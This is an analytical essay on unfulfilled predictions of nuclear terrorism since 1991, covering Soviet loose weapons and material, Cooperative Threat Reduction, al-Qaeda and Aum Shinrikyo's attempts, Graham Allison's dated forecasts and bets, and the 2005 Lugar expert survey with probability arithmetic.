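# Unfulfilled Predictions of Nuclear Terrorism and How Analysts Interpreted Them

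## What a terrorist nuclear attack would require, and when a forecast of one has failed

Nuclear terrorism, in the narrow sense, is the explosion of a nuclear weapon by a non-state group. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and more urgently after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and scholars warned that such an explosion was likely, and some gave a date. The best known is the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison 2018) looks back on Allison's 2004 book of the same name, which rated an attack within ten years "more likely than not". After those ten years passed without an attack, Allison gave much the same odds for the period up to the end of 2024, which also passed without one. As of December 2026, no terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study by the US science academies, found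 no known case in the preceding fifteen years of a terrorist group even acquiring one.

A period in which a feared event does not occur is a null record. Analysts disagree about what the null record for terrorist nuclear attacks proves, partly because many warnings are unclear about which event was expected, and by when.

### Explosion, dirty bomb and sabotage

Official definitions of nuclear terrorism are much wider than the one above. The 2005 United Nations definition covers any unlawful use of radioactive material intended to kill, injure, do serious damage or coerce. The National Academies follow this definition, so their study covers dirty bombs, hidden radiation sources and attacks on nuclear power plants, as well as stolen nuclear weapons and improvised nuclear devices (crude nuclear bombs built by a group from stolen or bought material).

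Nuclear explosions, sabotage of nuclear plants and dirty bombs differ enormously in the harm they could do. *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the deaths from a nuclear explosion in a city at tens or even hundreds of thousands, and cites a rough estimate of half a million for Manhattan. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It might kill nobody at once, though the disruption and cleanup could cost tens of billions of dollars. Sabotage of a nuclear plant falls between the two, and in the worst case could force people out of a large area for decades, as the Chernobyl accident did. The more harmful attacks are also harder to carry out. Hospitals and factories all over the world use radioactive sources, so a dirty bomb is far easier to make than a nuclear explosive.

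Nuclear terrorism on the wide definition has already happened, though none of the following incidents came close to a nuclear explosion. In November 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to look in a Moscow park, and the authorities dug up a small explosive package containing radioactive caesium. In August 2014 a saboteur caused the automatic shutdown of a reactor at Doel in Belgium. The Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland collection, lists 13 radiological events, ten of them by one person who posted envelopes of radioactive mineral to Japanese government offices over three days.

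Headlines also blur the difference between nuclear and radiological threats. *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* (Walla, June 2026) pointed to two incidents on European soil on the same day, both radiological. Statistics on missing material need careful reading because they often combine the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports that 359 of these had a likely link to trafficking or malicious use. But most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).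 Such sources could be used in a dirty bomb but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

### The stages of an attack

To cause a nuclear explosion, a group must complete several stages, and failure at any one ends the attempt. Moore's *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on Allison's book and another from 2005, lists "four M's": the motivation to use such a weapon, the material, the "mind-power" to design and assemble a device, and its movement to the target. Detonation is a fifth stage. The National Academies expect an improvised device to be unreliable, with a yield its builders could not predict.

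Motive rules out many groups. The other book Moore reviewed, *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* by Charles Ferguson, William Potter and colleagues, sorts groups by what they could gain. An apocalyptic sect such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, might want a nuclear catastrophe for its own sake. A separatist movement might gain more from owning a bomb than from using it. Most groups keep to methods they know. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that al-Qaeda was probably the only network that met the requirements for a nuclear attack, and Moore found this much more realistic than Allison's longer list of suspects, which included the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. By 2018 Allison was stressing a different limit, organisational capability, because few of the many people who wanted to carry out large attacks could plan and run one.

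A group could in principle obtain a finished weapon instead of building one. The Belfer Center considers this less likely, because nuclear weapons are large, easy to count and generally well guarded, and no one is known to have stolen one. The National Academies also call it highly unlikely that a terrorist group would obtain a state's weapon. A government that supplied one would risk having forensic analysis trace the weapon back to it.

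An attack can fail at any stage, so the absence of one does not show which stage prevented it. Guards may have stopped thieves, or no thieves may have come. It helps to estimate exposure, which is the time, or the number of attempts, during which an attack could really have happened. If several capable groups tried and failed over ten years, that would be strong evidence that the barriers hold, whereas ten years without a serious attempt would be very little evidence about the barriers, though some evidence about motive. Near misses, in which one or more barriers failed but the harm did not follow, can help to tell these situations apart.

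### Why the material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion requires weapons-usable material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Truthout's *Nuclear Terrorism* quotes Allison as saying, "No fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism." In this debate, "fissile material" and "weapons-usable material" mean the same thing. The National Academies conclude that getting enough weapons-usable material remains the most significant barrier to making an improvised nuclear device, ahead of a lack of expertise.

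Producing weapons-usable material takes large specialised plants that no terrorist group has ever had, so a group must get the material from someone who already holds it. That gives governments a limited number of places to guard. Security policy focuses heavily on these sites because material is much harder to intercept once it has left them, as borders are long and the traffic across them is immense. Russia and the United States together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, according to the 2026 Nuclear Security Index of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. NTI (2026) also found that stocks were growing in a number of countries, mainly those that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

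Allison and Moore agree that getting nuclear material is the main obstacle but disagree about how hard it is. Allison's book called it a modest barrier for a determined group. Moore answered that the black market was tiny and undeveloped. Of the 662 confirmed trafficking incidents in the IAEA's database by the end of 2004, only 18 involved material that could have brought someone closer to building a bomb, and all of it together would not have been enough for one. The Belfer Center counts nearly 20 well-documented seizures of stolen uranium or plutonium between 1992 and 2018, none large enough for a weapon.

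Seizures, however, reveal only the smugglers who were caught. Rensselaer Lee, who has written on the trade, warned Congress that skilled smugglers are much less likely to be caught. Robin Frost, a Canadian government analyst, called it sophistry to treat the failure to find a large market as proof that it is well hidden. Lee's warning is a good reason not to treat the seizures as a complete count, but it is not evidence of a larger trade.

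### What makes a forecast testable

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) breaks a risk down into four questions: what can happen, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what time horizon. For anyone to later judge a forecast right or wrong, it must define the event and give a place, a deadline, a probability, and any condition it depends on.

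Allison's 2004 forecast does well by this standard. It covered a successful nuclear explosion by terrorists anywhere in the world. Allison also warned in the book of an "American Hiroshima", so an explosion in Asia would have fulfilled one prediction and not the other. "The decade ahead" and "more likely than not" are a little vague as a deadline and a probability, but Allison made both exact by betting colleagues $51 against their $49 that an attack would come before 31 December 2014.

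Other well-known figures are harder to use. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years, and the average answer was 29.2 percent. Writers on terrorism often cite this number, but the question also covered attacks by states, according to HSToday, a US homeland security publication. Almost 80 percent of the experts thought terrorists were the more likely attackers, but the 29.2 percent is still not a forecast of nuclear terrorism alone. Warnings without a date are even harder to use, because no number of quiet years could contradict them. Allison became known for such "when, not if" pronouncements, according to a US address on the New Paradigms Forum site. RAND's *Nuclear Terror* (2007), a commentary from the American research institute, summed up the history of nuclear terrorism as "There hasn't been any—yet", which would be equally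 true today.

The condition attached to a forecast is the hardest part to judge. Allison's published estimate held only "absent significant additional preventive actions", so it no longer applies if governments took such actions. But nobody defined "significant" beforehand, so a forecaster can always argue afterwards that the condition wasn't met. Allison's bets, as he describes them, had no such condition, and he accepts that he lost them. A related case is the self-defeating forecast, a warning that prompts action that prevents the attack. The absence of an attack would then be a sign that the warning succeeded, but one would have to show that the warning led to the action and that the action prevented the attack.

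### What one miss can show

A decade without an attack refutes a forecast that one was certain in that time, but not a forecast that put the chance at 51 percent. The second forecast implies a 49 percent chance of no attack, so a quiet decade is about as surprising as tails on a coin toss. Allison makes this argument with a slightly weighted coin, and adds that it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to prove the estimate wrong. The arithmetic roughly supports this. If every decade carries a 51 percent risk, the chance of five quiet ones in a row is 0.49 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. Five is the smallest number of decades for which the chance falls below 5 percent, a common threshold in statistics.

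Surviving such a weak test gives Allison's estimate little support, though. An estimate of 5 percent for the ten-year risk implied a 95 percent chance of a decade without an attack, compared with 49 percent under Allison's estimate. The record was therefore nearly twice as probable under the lower estimate. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the record favours one estimate over another. A ratio of about two favours the lower estimate only slightly.

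The coin is also a simplification, because its odds stay the same from toss to toss. The National Academies caution in their 2023 study that past statistics hold only if the system that produced them has not changed, and both terrorist groups and nuclear security have changed a good deal since 2004. The Belfer Center goes further and calls the probability of a deliberate act a metaphor, because the chance is zero unless some group makes a focused effort, and the explosion happens if a group overcomes every obstacle. This is a fair warning against false precision, but anyone can still check a forecast with a deadline against events.

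Forecasters also quote risks over different periods, some per year and some per decade, and the two need converting before anyone can compare them. Let *p* be the annual probability, the chance of at least one attack in a year. The chance of a quiet year is then 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent of each other, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, and the chance of at least one attack in the decade is whatever remains:

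1 − (1 − *p*)^10

If the annual probability is 7 percent, the probability of at least one attack in a decade is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent. Allison's 51 percent for a decade corresponds to slightly under 7 percent a year. Multiplying 7 percent by ten gives 70 percent, which is much too high because it counts decades with two or more attacks more than once.

### Three explanations of the null record

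One explanation for the lack of an attack is that forecasters overestimated the risk, because an attack was always much harder, or much less attractive to terrorists, than they believed. Another is that the danger was real, but governments reduced it by securing nuclear material and breaking up the groups that wanted it. The third is that an attack could well have happened but by luck did not.

Writers tend to favour one of these explanations. HSToday credits security, which it finds more compelling than alarmism. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (2016), the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins calls the threat overblown, while the former CIA official John Lauder says it is growing. In his introduction to the paper, Henry Sokolski advises against thinking either of them wrong. The Belfer Center gives most of the credit to policy but allows for some luck and some misperception.

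All three can be partly true. If the real ten-year risk in 2004 had been 20 percent rather than 51, and new security measures had then cut it to 10 percent, the forecast would have been too high, the measures would have worked, and the world would still have faced a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear attack. A decade without an attack looks the same whatever the mix, so working out the proportions requires other evidence, such as what al-Qaeda attempted, where the seized uranium came from, and how well the storage sites were guarded.

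## 1991 to 2001: Fear of loose Soviet weapons and the first warnings with a deadline

Warnings about nuclear terrorism began soon after the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed them, said that three or four men who smuggled in the parts of a bomb could destroy New York. Thirty years later the physicist Theodore Taylor warned that in ten or fifteen years it would be too late to stop people making bombs from stolen material. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, cites both as early examples of alarmism. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, adds a pundit's 1960 claim that several nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years, and a scientist's 1974 suggestion that a deadly explosion would come every four or five years. As Mueller quotes them, neither man was speaking specifically about terrorists.

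### A superpower's arsenal in a collapsing state

Before the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, it was hard to say where terrorists would get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. The collapse made Soviet stockpiles a possible source. According to Allison (2012), in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*, about 35,000 nuclear weapons were spread across thousands of sites. More than 3,000 of them were strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, mostly on long-range missiles. Tactical weapons, built for the battlefield, would have been more useful to terrorists, and some were small enough to fit into a duffel bag.

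Nobody outside Moscow knew how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had. Allison wrote in 2018 that 22,000 had been scattered across 14 of the 15 newly independent states. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives a range of estimates from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. US intelligence analysts gave a lower range, 7,500 to 15,000, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (November 1991). They counted 146 storage locations, almost 60 percent of them in Russia and most of the others in Ukraine and Belarus. Allison's figure is therefore at the top of the range, and the weapons were less widely scattered than his description suggests. Even the lower estimates were a cause for concern, because a terrorist group would need only one weapon.

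There were good reasons to doubt that the guards could cope. The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear sites mainly by controlling its whole population, with secret police, closed borders and isolated staff. Individual sites lacked many protections that were normal in the United States, as American diplomats in Moscow reported in 1994. Soviet planners had worried about attackers from outside and found it almost unthinkable that an employee would steal, according to the US National Intelligence Council's *Annual Report to Congress on the Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities* (2002). After 1991 employees became the main worry, because many were poor and some were desperate. In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at the two weapons design centres had not received that month's salaries, in a letter published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary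 Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016). In 1997 the directorate that guards Russia's warheads closed a storage site because workers there were on hunger strike.

Dick Cheney, the US secretary of defense, gave the best-known expression of this fear in a television interview on 15 December 1991. He assumed a stockpile of 25,000 to 30,000 weapons and said that even if the Soviets did an excellent job and kept control of 99 percent, as many as 250 could escape their control. Allison and others later called this a prediction that 250 weapons would go missing, but it reads more like an illustration, since Cheney picked 99 percent as an example of a very good result. Even a 99.996 percent success rate would have meant losing one weapon out of 25,000, so his arithmetic mostly shows how close to perfect the guarding had to be.

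Cheney's next answer was a forecast. Asked what the United States could do, he replied that the only realistic course was to expect nuclear weapons to spread as a result of the breakup (Allison, 2021, *Good News from the Russian Front*). He gave no date and did not specify whether the weapons would go to states or to terrorists.

### Where the weapons went

Allison reported in 2012, and again in December 2021, that nobody had found a single former Soviet nuclear weapon outside Russian control. General Igor Valynkin, who was responsible for storing Russia's warheads, said in August 2000 that nobody had even attempted to steal one. He had an interest in saying so, and a well-hidden theft is still conceivable. But warheads need regular maintenance, and a Russian weapons-industry official said in 1994 that their permitted lifespan was 12 years, so one stolen in 1991 would have been past that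 limit by 2003. Highly enriched uranium lasts far longer, which is one reason to worry more about missing material than about missing weapons.

Soviet tactical nuclear weapons returned to Russia quickly. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons from overseas, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. That December Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to return all the tactical weapons on their territory by 1 July 1992, and they did. The withdrawal was nearly complete by spring 1992, according to *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler, 1999). It left Russian depots badly overcrowded, with unofficial Russian estimates ranging from 118 to 220 percent of capacity. The weapons were no longer in unstable republics, but Russia could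 not always pay the guards at its depots.

Most of the credit for the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons to Russia probably belongs to the Russian military and to the pledges that Bush and Gorbachev exchanged. Blanton and Savranskaya give much of it to Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US programme that paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons and materials. Bush signed the programme into law on 12 December 1991. Later that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Advise Republics on Junking A-Arms*, American officials were still waiting for the Soviet military to explain how it would spend money for warhead containers, and one official said that many Soviet officers felt they did not need American help. The tactical weapons were all in Russia about six months later, so it is hard to see how American money could have done much to bring them back.

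### How Cooperative Threat Reduction began

Congress, rather than Cheney's department, initiated the programme. Two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, had run out of time to hold hearings, so they attached an amendment to a defence spending bill. It allowed the secretary of defense to spend $400 million of the existing budget to help secure and eliminate Soviet nuclear weapons.

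The programme's clearest early success was the removal of all strategic warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by the end of 1996. Ukraine had inherited enough of them to become the world's third-largest nuclear power, and many Ukrainians saw them as protection against Russia. The Clinton administration offered programme money and closer relations. Allison, who helped design this policy as an assistant secretary of defense, describes the aid as the Ukrainian government's best source of scarce dollars. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send every warhead to Russia in return for reactor fuel and formal assurances of its independence and territorial integrity.

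In Russia the programme bought fences, sensors and alarms for weapons depots, computers to track warheads, safer railcars to move them, and blankets to shield them from gunfire in transit. It also supplied lie detectors and drug tests for checking the guards. In October 1996 officials also spent $5,000 on lunch, dinner and mementos to mark the dismantling of a missile and the destruction of its silo in Ukraine.

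Work on uranium and plutonium went more slowly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2000 report from the auditors of the US Congress, put the amount of material highly attractive to thieves at about 650 metric tons, enough for 40,000 bombs. The United States agreed in 1993 to help Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan control their civilian material, and in April 1994 American laboratories began working directly with Russian sites, according to the GAO. Both governments had reservations. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service had warned Yeltsin in 1992 that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian weapons to bring them under US control, and American officials complained that Russians were diverting the money.

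According to GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, US-funded work was by that February improving security for 192 metric tons of material, about a third of the 603 metric tons that GAO thought Russia had inherited. Because of Russian secrecy, the Americans still had no access to several hundred tons more, and the US Department of Energy did not expect to finish until 2020. According to a Russian press report in August 2000, Valynkin complained that his forces had installed only a third of the equipment they had received for the weapons depots.

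The programme was still useful. The National Academies judged in a study that the situation would undoubtedly have been far more dangerous without it, and a senior Russian official said in 1999 that cooperation had strengthened security at many sites. But in its first decade the programme achieved most with strategic warheads, which are large and heavy and would have been of little use to terrorists, and much less with the loose material that a group would need to build a bomb.

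### Thieves without customers

People stole weapons-usable uranium in the 1990s. The National Intelligence Council lists thefts of 1.5 kilograms from the Luch Production Association, a Russian nuclear enterprise, in 1992 and 3 kilograms in Moscow in 1994. Both lots were enriched to 90 percent, which is weapons grade. In 1993 a Russian naval officer took about 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a military investigator remarked that stealing potatoes would have been harder. Bulgarian authorities seized 4 grams of highly enriched uranium in 1999 that probably came from Russia.

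These four cases add up to about 8.5 kilograms, or about a third of the smallest amount of highly enriched uranium that could make a bomb, which is about 25 kilograms according to GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001). In a fifth case, a Russian official said that thieves in the Chelyabinsk region had taken enough material for a bomb in 1998. US intelligence could not confirm the theft, but if the official was right, it was far bigger than the other four combined.

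The known thieves were mostly amateurs. Harvard Magazine's *Gone Fission* reported in 1996 that people had tried six times since 1991 to sell weapons-usable material smuggled out of Russia, and that European police had stopped them every time. The Cato Institute adds that none of the uranium thieves had a buyer in advance, and that police caught nearly all of them while they were looking for one. The only buyers seem to have been government agents running stings. These are only the thieves police caught, though, and a thief who already had a buyer would have been harder to catch. The National Intelligence Council thought some smuggling had gone undetected but did not know how much.

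Even so, the thefts show that security was poor. At least in the early 1990s, employees with no special skill could walk out with kilograms of bomb material. A rich and patient buyer might have obtained enough material for a bomb from several such thefts. The lack of buyers therefore probably did more than security to prevent an attack in those years.

Reports of attempted theft then fell sharply. A Russian deputy minister counted 21 from 1991 to 1994 and two from 1995 to 1999. The count alone does not show why they fell. The National Intelligence Council offered three possible reasons: better security paid for by the United States, less smuggling, or smugglers who had learned to avoid detection.

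Poor record-keeping made it even harder to know what was missing. In 1994 the United States removed about 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, and American officials measured 4 percent more of it than the local staff had estimated. Allison applied the same 4 percent error to the entire Soviet stockpile and arrived at enough material for about 4,000 bombs. The Kazakh discrepancy was a surplus, so his figure is not an estimate of missing material. But a site that cannot measure its uranium to within 4 percent might not notice a theft of a few kilograms.

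### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

In the 1970s and 1980s, intelligence agencies thought that terrorists might well manage to build a crude bomb if they got the nuclear material, but that killing on such a scale would not serve their political aims. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, argue that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda proved the second assumption wrong, because both wanted mass casualties and made serious efforts to get nuclear weapons.

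Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a large following in Russia. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there, and its members asked about buying a warhead in Russia. Both efforts failed. Uranium from the ground can't be used in a bomb without an enrichment plant, and nobody sold the sect a weapon. It concentrated on nerve gas instead, apparently spending about $30 million on making sarin alone. Its failure to buy a warhead is significant because it tried in the early 1990s, when security in Russia was at its worst.

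Accounts of al-Qaeda's efforts conflict. Bunn and colleagues, who draw heavily on former CIA officials, describe an organised programme whose chief reported to Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. In the weeks before the September 2001 attacks, bin Laden and al-Zawahiri discussed nuclear weapons at length with two Pakistani nuclear scientists. The group also tested conventional explosives for the programme in the Afghan desert. In 2002 and 2003, after losing its Afghan base, al-Qaeda tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons.

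The Cato Institute considers the evidence that al-Qaeda sought nuclear weapons skimpy. The commission on the September 2001 attacks wrote that the group had pursued them for at least ten years. The commission's only substantial evidence was an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993, in which swindlers supposedly cheated the group. That story came from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda. The man who supposedly made the purchase later said it never happened, and so did a Sudanese intelligence agent. A computer recovered from the group showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for unconventional weapons, apparently all for chemical and perhaps biological work. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September attacks, reportedly said the nuclear effort never went beyond searching the internet.

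Both versions are hard for outsiders to check. A prisoner like Mohammed had reason to play down what the group had done, and one computer may not have held all of the group's accounts. If the explosives tests took place, someone in al-Qaeda had moved beyond reading to practical work. But in neither version did al-Qaeda obtain any weapons-usable material, and the American specialists who examined documents and sites in Afghanistan after the invasion found no sign of any. Soon after the September attacks, US intelligence judged that a crude bomb was "well within" al-Qaeda's abilities if it could get the material, but neither al-Qaeda nor Aum ever did.

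Only two groups are known to have tried to acquire a nuclear weapon in these years, and neither obtained the material to build one. Their failures show that the material was hard for outsiders to get even when insiders were stealing it, but two attempts are too few to show how a better-organised buyer would have fared.

### The first forecast with a deadline

Allison first put a date on the danger in *Must We Wait for the Nuclear Morning After?*, published in the *Washington Post* on 30 April 1995, eleven days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Allison (1995) wrote that "in the absence of a determined program of action" there was "every reason to anticipate acts of nuclear terrorism against American targets". His deadline, "before this decade is out", was less than five years away. He gave no probability and did not define nuclear terrorism, though his examples were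 nuclear explosions in Oklahoma City and Manhattan. Other warnings of the time were vaguer still. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction "in the foreseeable future". His prediction had no deadline and also covered chemical and biological weapons.

The decade ended without an attack. Part of Allison's evidence had been weak. He wrote that growing amounts of nuclear material were leaving Russia, and that Slovak authorities had just seized 80 pounds (36 kilograms) of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. That would have been about four times as much as all the confirmed thefts listed above. The National Intelligence Council later included no such theft in its list, and warned that press reports often mistook ordinary or low-enriched uranium for bomb material. Allison expected much more material to leave Russia,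 but in the following years Russian officials reported far fewer attempted thefts.

The United States did act, which is the obvious defence of Allison's conditional forecast, but its efforts fell short of the determined programme he had described. He wanted to secure 30,000 weapons at $1 million each, a total of $30 billion, with Europe and Japan sharing the cost. He thought this possible but unlikely, and it did not happen. Cooperative Threat Reduction began at about $400 million a year. At the end of the Clinton administration, an official task force found that the effort still left an "unacceptable risk of failure" and estimated that finishing the job would cost $30 billion. Allison did not think the government had dealt with the problem either, and in *Russia's 'Loose Nukes'* (2000) he called Russia's arsenal a real danger that "continues to be widely ignored".

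By Allison's own standard, there was no determined programme, yet no attack occurred. He could reply that the smaller effort was enough to prevent one, but then the danger was more manageable than he had claimed in 1995. If "every reason to anticipate" meant roughly even odds, the lack of an attack counts only modestly against him, as it does with his later forecast.

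## 2001 to 2008: The forecasts that named a decade

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, forecasts of nuclear terrorism became more frequent and more exact. Allison's 1995 warning had a deadline but no probability. By 2008, several prominent Americans had made forecasts with both. If the highest estimate held for ten years, an attack would be almost certain.

At first most officials expected further conventional attacks. Mueller (2012), in *Terror predictions*, collected dated statements from these years. In the autumn of 2001 almost everyone in US intelligence thought a second and worse wave of attacks was imminent. In 2002 federal officials told reporters that 2,000 to 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were living in the United States. Rudy Giuliani, mayor of New York in 2001, recalled in 2005 that any security expert would have predicted dozens of attacks over many years. Mueller is a sceptic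 who mostly collected failed predictions, so his list can't show how typical they were, but it is useful for their wording and dates.

The US government gave an early official warning with a deadline in a report to the United Nations dated 17 April 2003 and sent under the name of its ambassador, John Negroponte. It saw a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within two years, according to CBS News. Reuters' *US sees likely Al Qaeda WMD attack within two years* (2003) carried the same sentence. The warning gave no percentage or target, and even a failed attempt at a chemical attack would have fulfilled it. Later retellings narrowed the warning. Andrew Stigler of the US Naval War College, for example, reviewing Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* in 2011, described it as a prediction that al-Qaeda would try to use a nuclear weapon on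 the United States. The much broader original should not count as a failed forecast of nuclear terrorism.

In August 2004 a *New York Times* column reported that William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, saw an even chance of a nuclear terrorist strike within the decade, meaning the next six years.

### Allison's forecast and his bets

Allison published *Nuclear Terrorism* the same year. As Mueller transcribes the key passage, Allison judged that on the current path "a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the decade ahead" was more likely than not. In a talk in November 2004, he spoke of a bomb in an American city. When he restated the forecast in April 2008, in The Washington Times article *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, he wrote of "one of the great cities of the world". In his 2018 summary, the forecast covers an explosion anywhere in the world. The same odds were a bolder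 claim in the book, because an attack on America cannot be more likely than an attack somewhere in the world.

The condition attached to Allison's forecast also varied. In the 2004 talk he assumed that everything would stay "on autopilot", and in the 2008 article he assumed that governments would do "no more and no less than they are doing today". In 2018 he recalled the condition as the absence of significant new prevention. Taken literally, the 2008 wording makes the forecast impossible to test, because no government does exactly the same thing for ten years.

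Allison's bets of $51 against $49 had no such condition, so they are the clearest version of the forecast. He would break even on average only if the chance of an attack was 51 percent.

An unconditional bet should also account for the chance that governments will act. Allison believed that the measures he proposed would cut the risk to nearly zero. If he gave governments a one-in-four chance of adopting them, the risk on the current path would have to be 68 percent (0.51 divided by 0.75) for the bets to be fair. So either he expected governments to do very little, or he thought the risk was higher than the figure he published. Or he may not have worked it out this carefully, since the stakes were small.

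### Inevitable and preventable

Allison argued that nuclear terrorism was inevitable if governments continued as they were, but preventable if they changed course. His book makes the case for inevitability in its first half and for prevention in its second, and critics replied that an attack could not be both inevitable and preventable. He proposed "three no's": no loose nuclear weapons or material, no new national production of weapons-usable material, and no new nuclear states. For the first, he wanted Russia and the United States to guard their stocks as securely as the gold in Fort Knox.

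Allison says his critics were not persuaded until the investor Warren Buffett supplied a better argument. Buffett, whose companies include large reinsurers, reasoned from annual probabilities. Allison illustrated this with two charts. In the first, the chance of an attack is 10 percent every year, so the chance of 50 years without one is 0.9 to the 50th power, or 0.5 percent. That leaves a 99.5 percent chance of at least one attack. In the second, governments have cut the annual risk to 1 percent, and the chance of 50 years without an attack rises to 0.99 to the 50th power, or 60.5 percent.

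This resolves the contradiction, but it makes both words weaker than they sound. Any constant yearly risk makes an attack almost certain eventually. At 1 percent a year, it takes more than 500 years to reach the 99.5 percent in the first chart. Even in the chart where prevention succeeds, the chance of a nuclear attack within 50 years is 39.5 percent.

Allison chose the 10 percent as an illustration, so the charts are not evidence for the size of the risk either. His own forecast implied roughly 7 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, the chance of an attack within ten years would be 65 percent rather than 51 percent.

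### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Lugar, by then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to a larger group of 132 experts on weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, listed their names but not who gave which answer. He excluded serving members of the administration, tried to include both left and right, and wrote to several dozen experts abroad. He warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He had picked people whose opinions he respected, and some of them had helped to make the case that the danger was serious. Allison and Sam Nunn both replied, so the survey is not an independent check on Allison's forecast.

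For the nuclear question, experts estimated the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The biological, chemical and dirty-bomb questions, unlike the nuclear one, covered only terrorist attacks. Those attacks also had to be large, causing "numerous fatalities" for biological and chemical weapons, or affecting "a major portion of a city" for a dirty bomb. Between 79 and 83 experts answered each question.

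| Type of attack | Mean, 5 years | Median, 5 years | Mean, 10 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by anyone | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The median of 20 percent is a better guide to what a typical respondent thought than the famous mean of 29.2 percent. Four experts put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack at 100 percent, and without them the mean falls to about 25 percent. Only one expert answered zero. The five-year answers also varied widely. Nine of 82 experts thought the risk was at least 50 percent, and 32 put it at 5 percent or less. People with access to much the same public information differed by a factor of ten or more, which suggests they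 had no shared method for estimating the risk.

In the survey, 79 percent of experts (67 of 85) thought terrorists were likelier attackers than governments. An expert who thought terrorists only slightly likelier gave the same answer as one who was sure of it. The 79 percent is therefore a share of experts, not a probability, and multiplying it by 29.2 percent to get 23 percent does not give the experts' estimate for nuclear terrorism. Researchers were still reanalysing the survey in 2024.

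The nuclear answers don't support Lugar's conclusion that the danger was "increasing over time". A mean of 16.4 percent over five years works out at about 3.5 percent a year, and 29.2 percent over ten years at about 3.4 percent. The medians work out at 2.1 and 2.2 percent a year. The experts as a group apparently expected the annual risk to stay the same, and the ten-year figures are higher because terrorists would have more time.

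Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of an attack with any of the four weapons was as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. He acknowledged that one cannot simply combine the separate answers, because the risks are not independent. Yet his totals are close to the 48 and 67 percent one gets by treating the medians as independent. If the same groups and security failures lie behind several of these risks, the combined figure should be lower.

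Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons in the next ten years, which allows a rough check on the experts' judgment. The median answer was four, but only North Korea tested its first weapon in that time. The experts were badly wrong, and nearly all of them guessed too high. Just eight of the 77 who answered had predicted fewer than two new nuclear states. This was a single question, though, and it was about governments rather than terrorists.

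No dirty bomb affected a major part of a city in the following decade, although half the experts surveyed had put the risk at 40 percent or more. Better guarding of uranium and plutonium cannot explain this, because a dirty bomb needs neither. In his 2004 talk, Allison had called a dirty-bomb attack "long overdue" and "100 percent certain", though he gave no deadline and expected little harm from the radiation.

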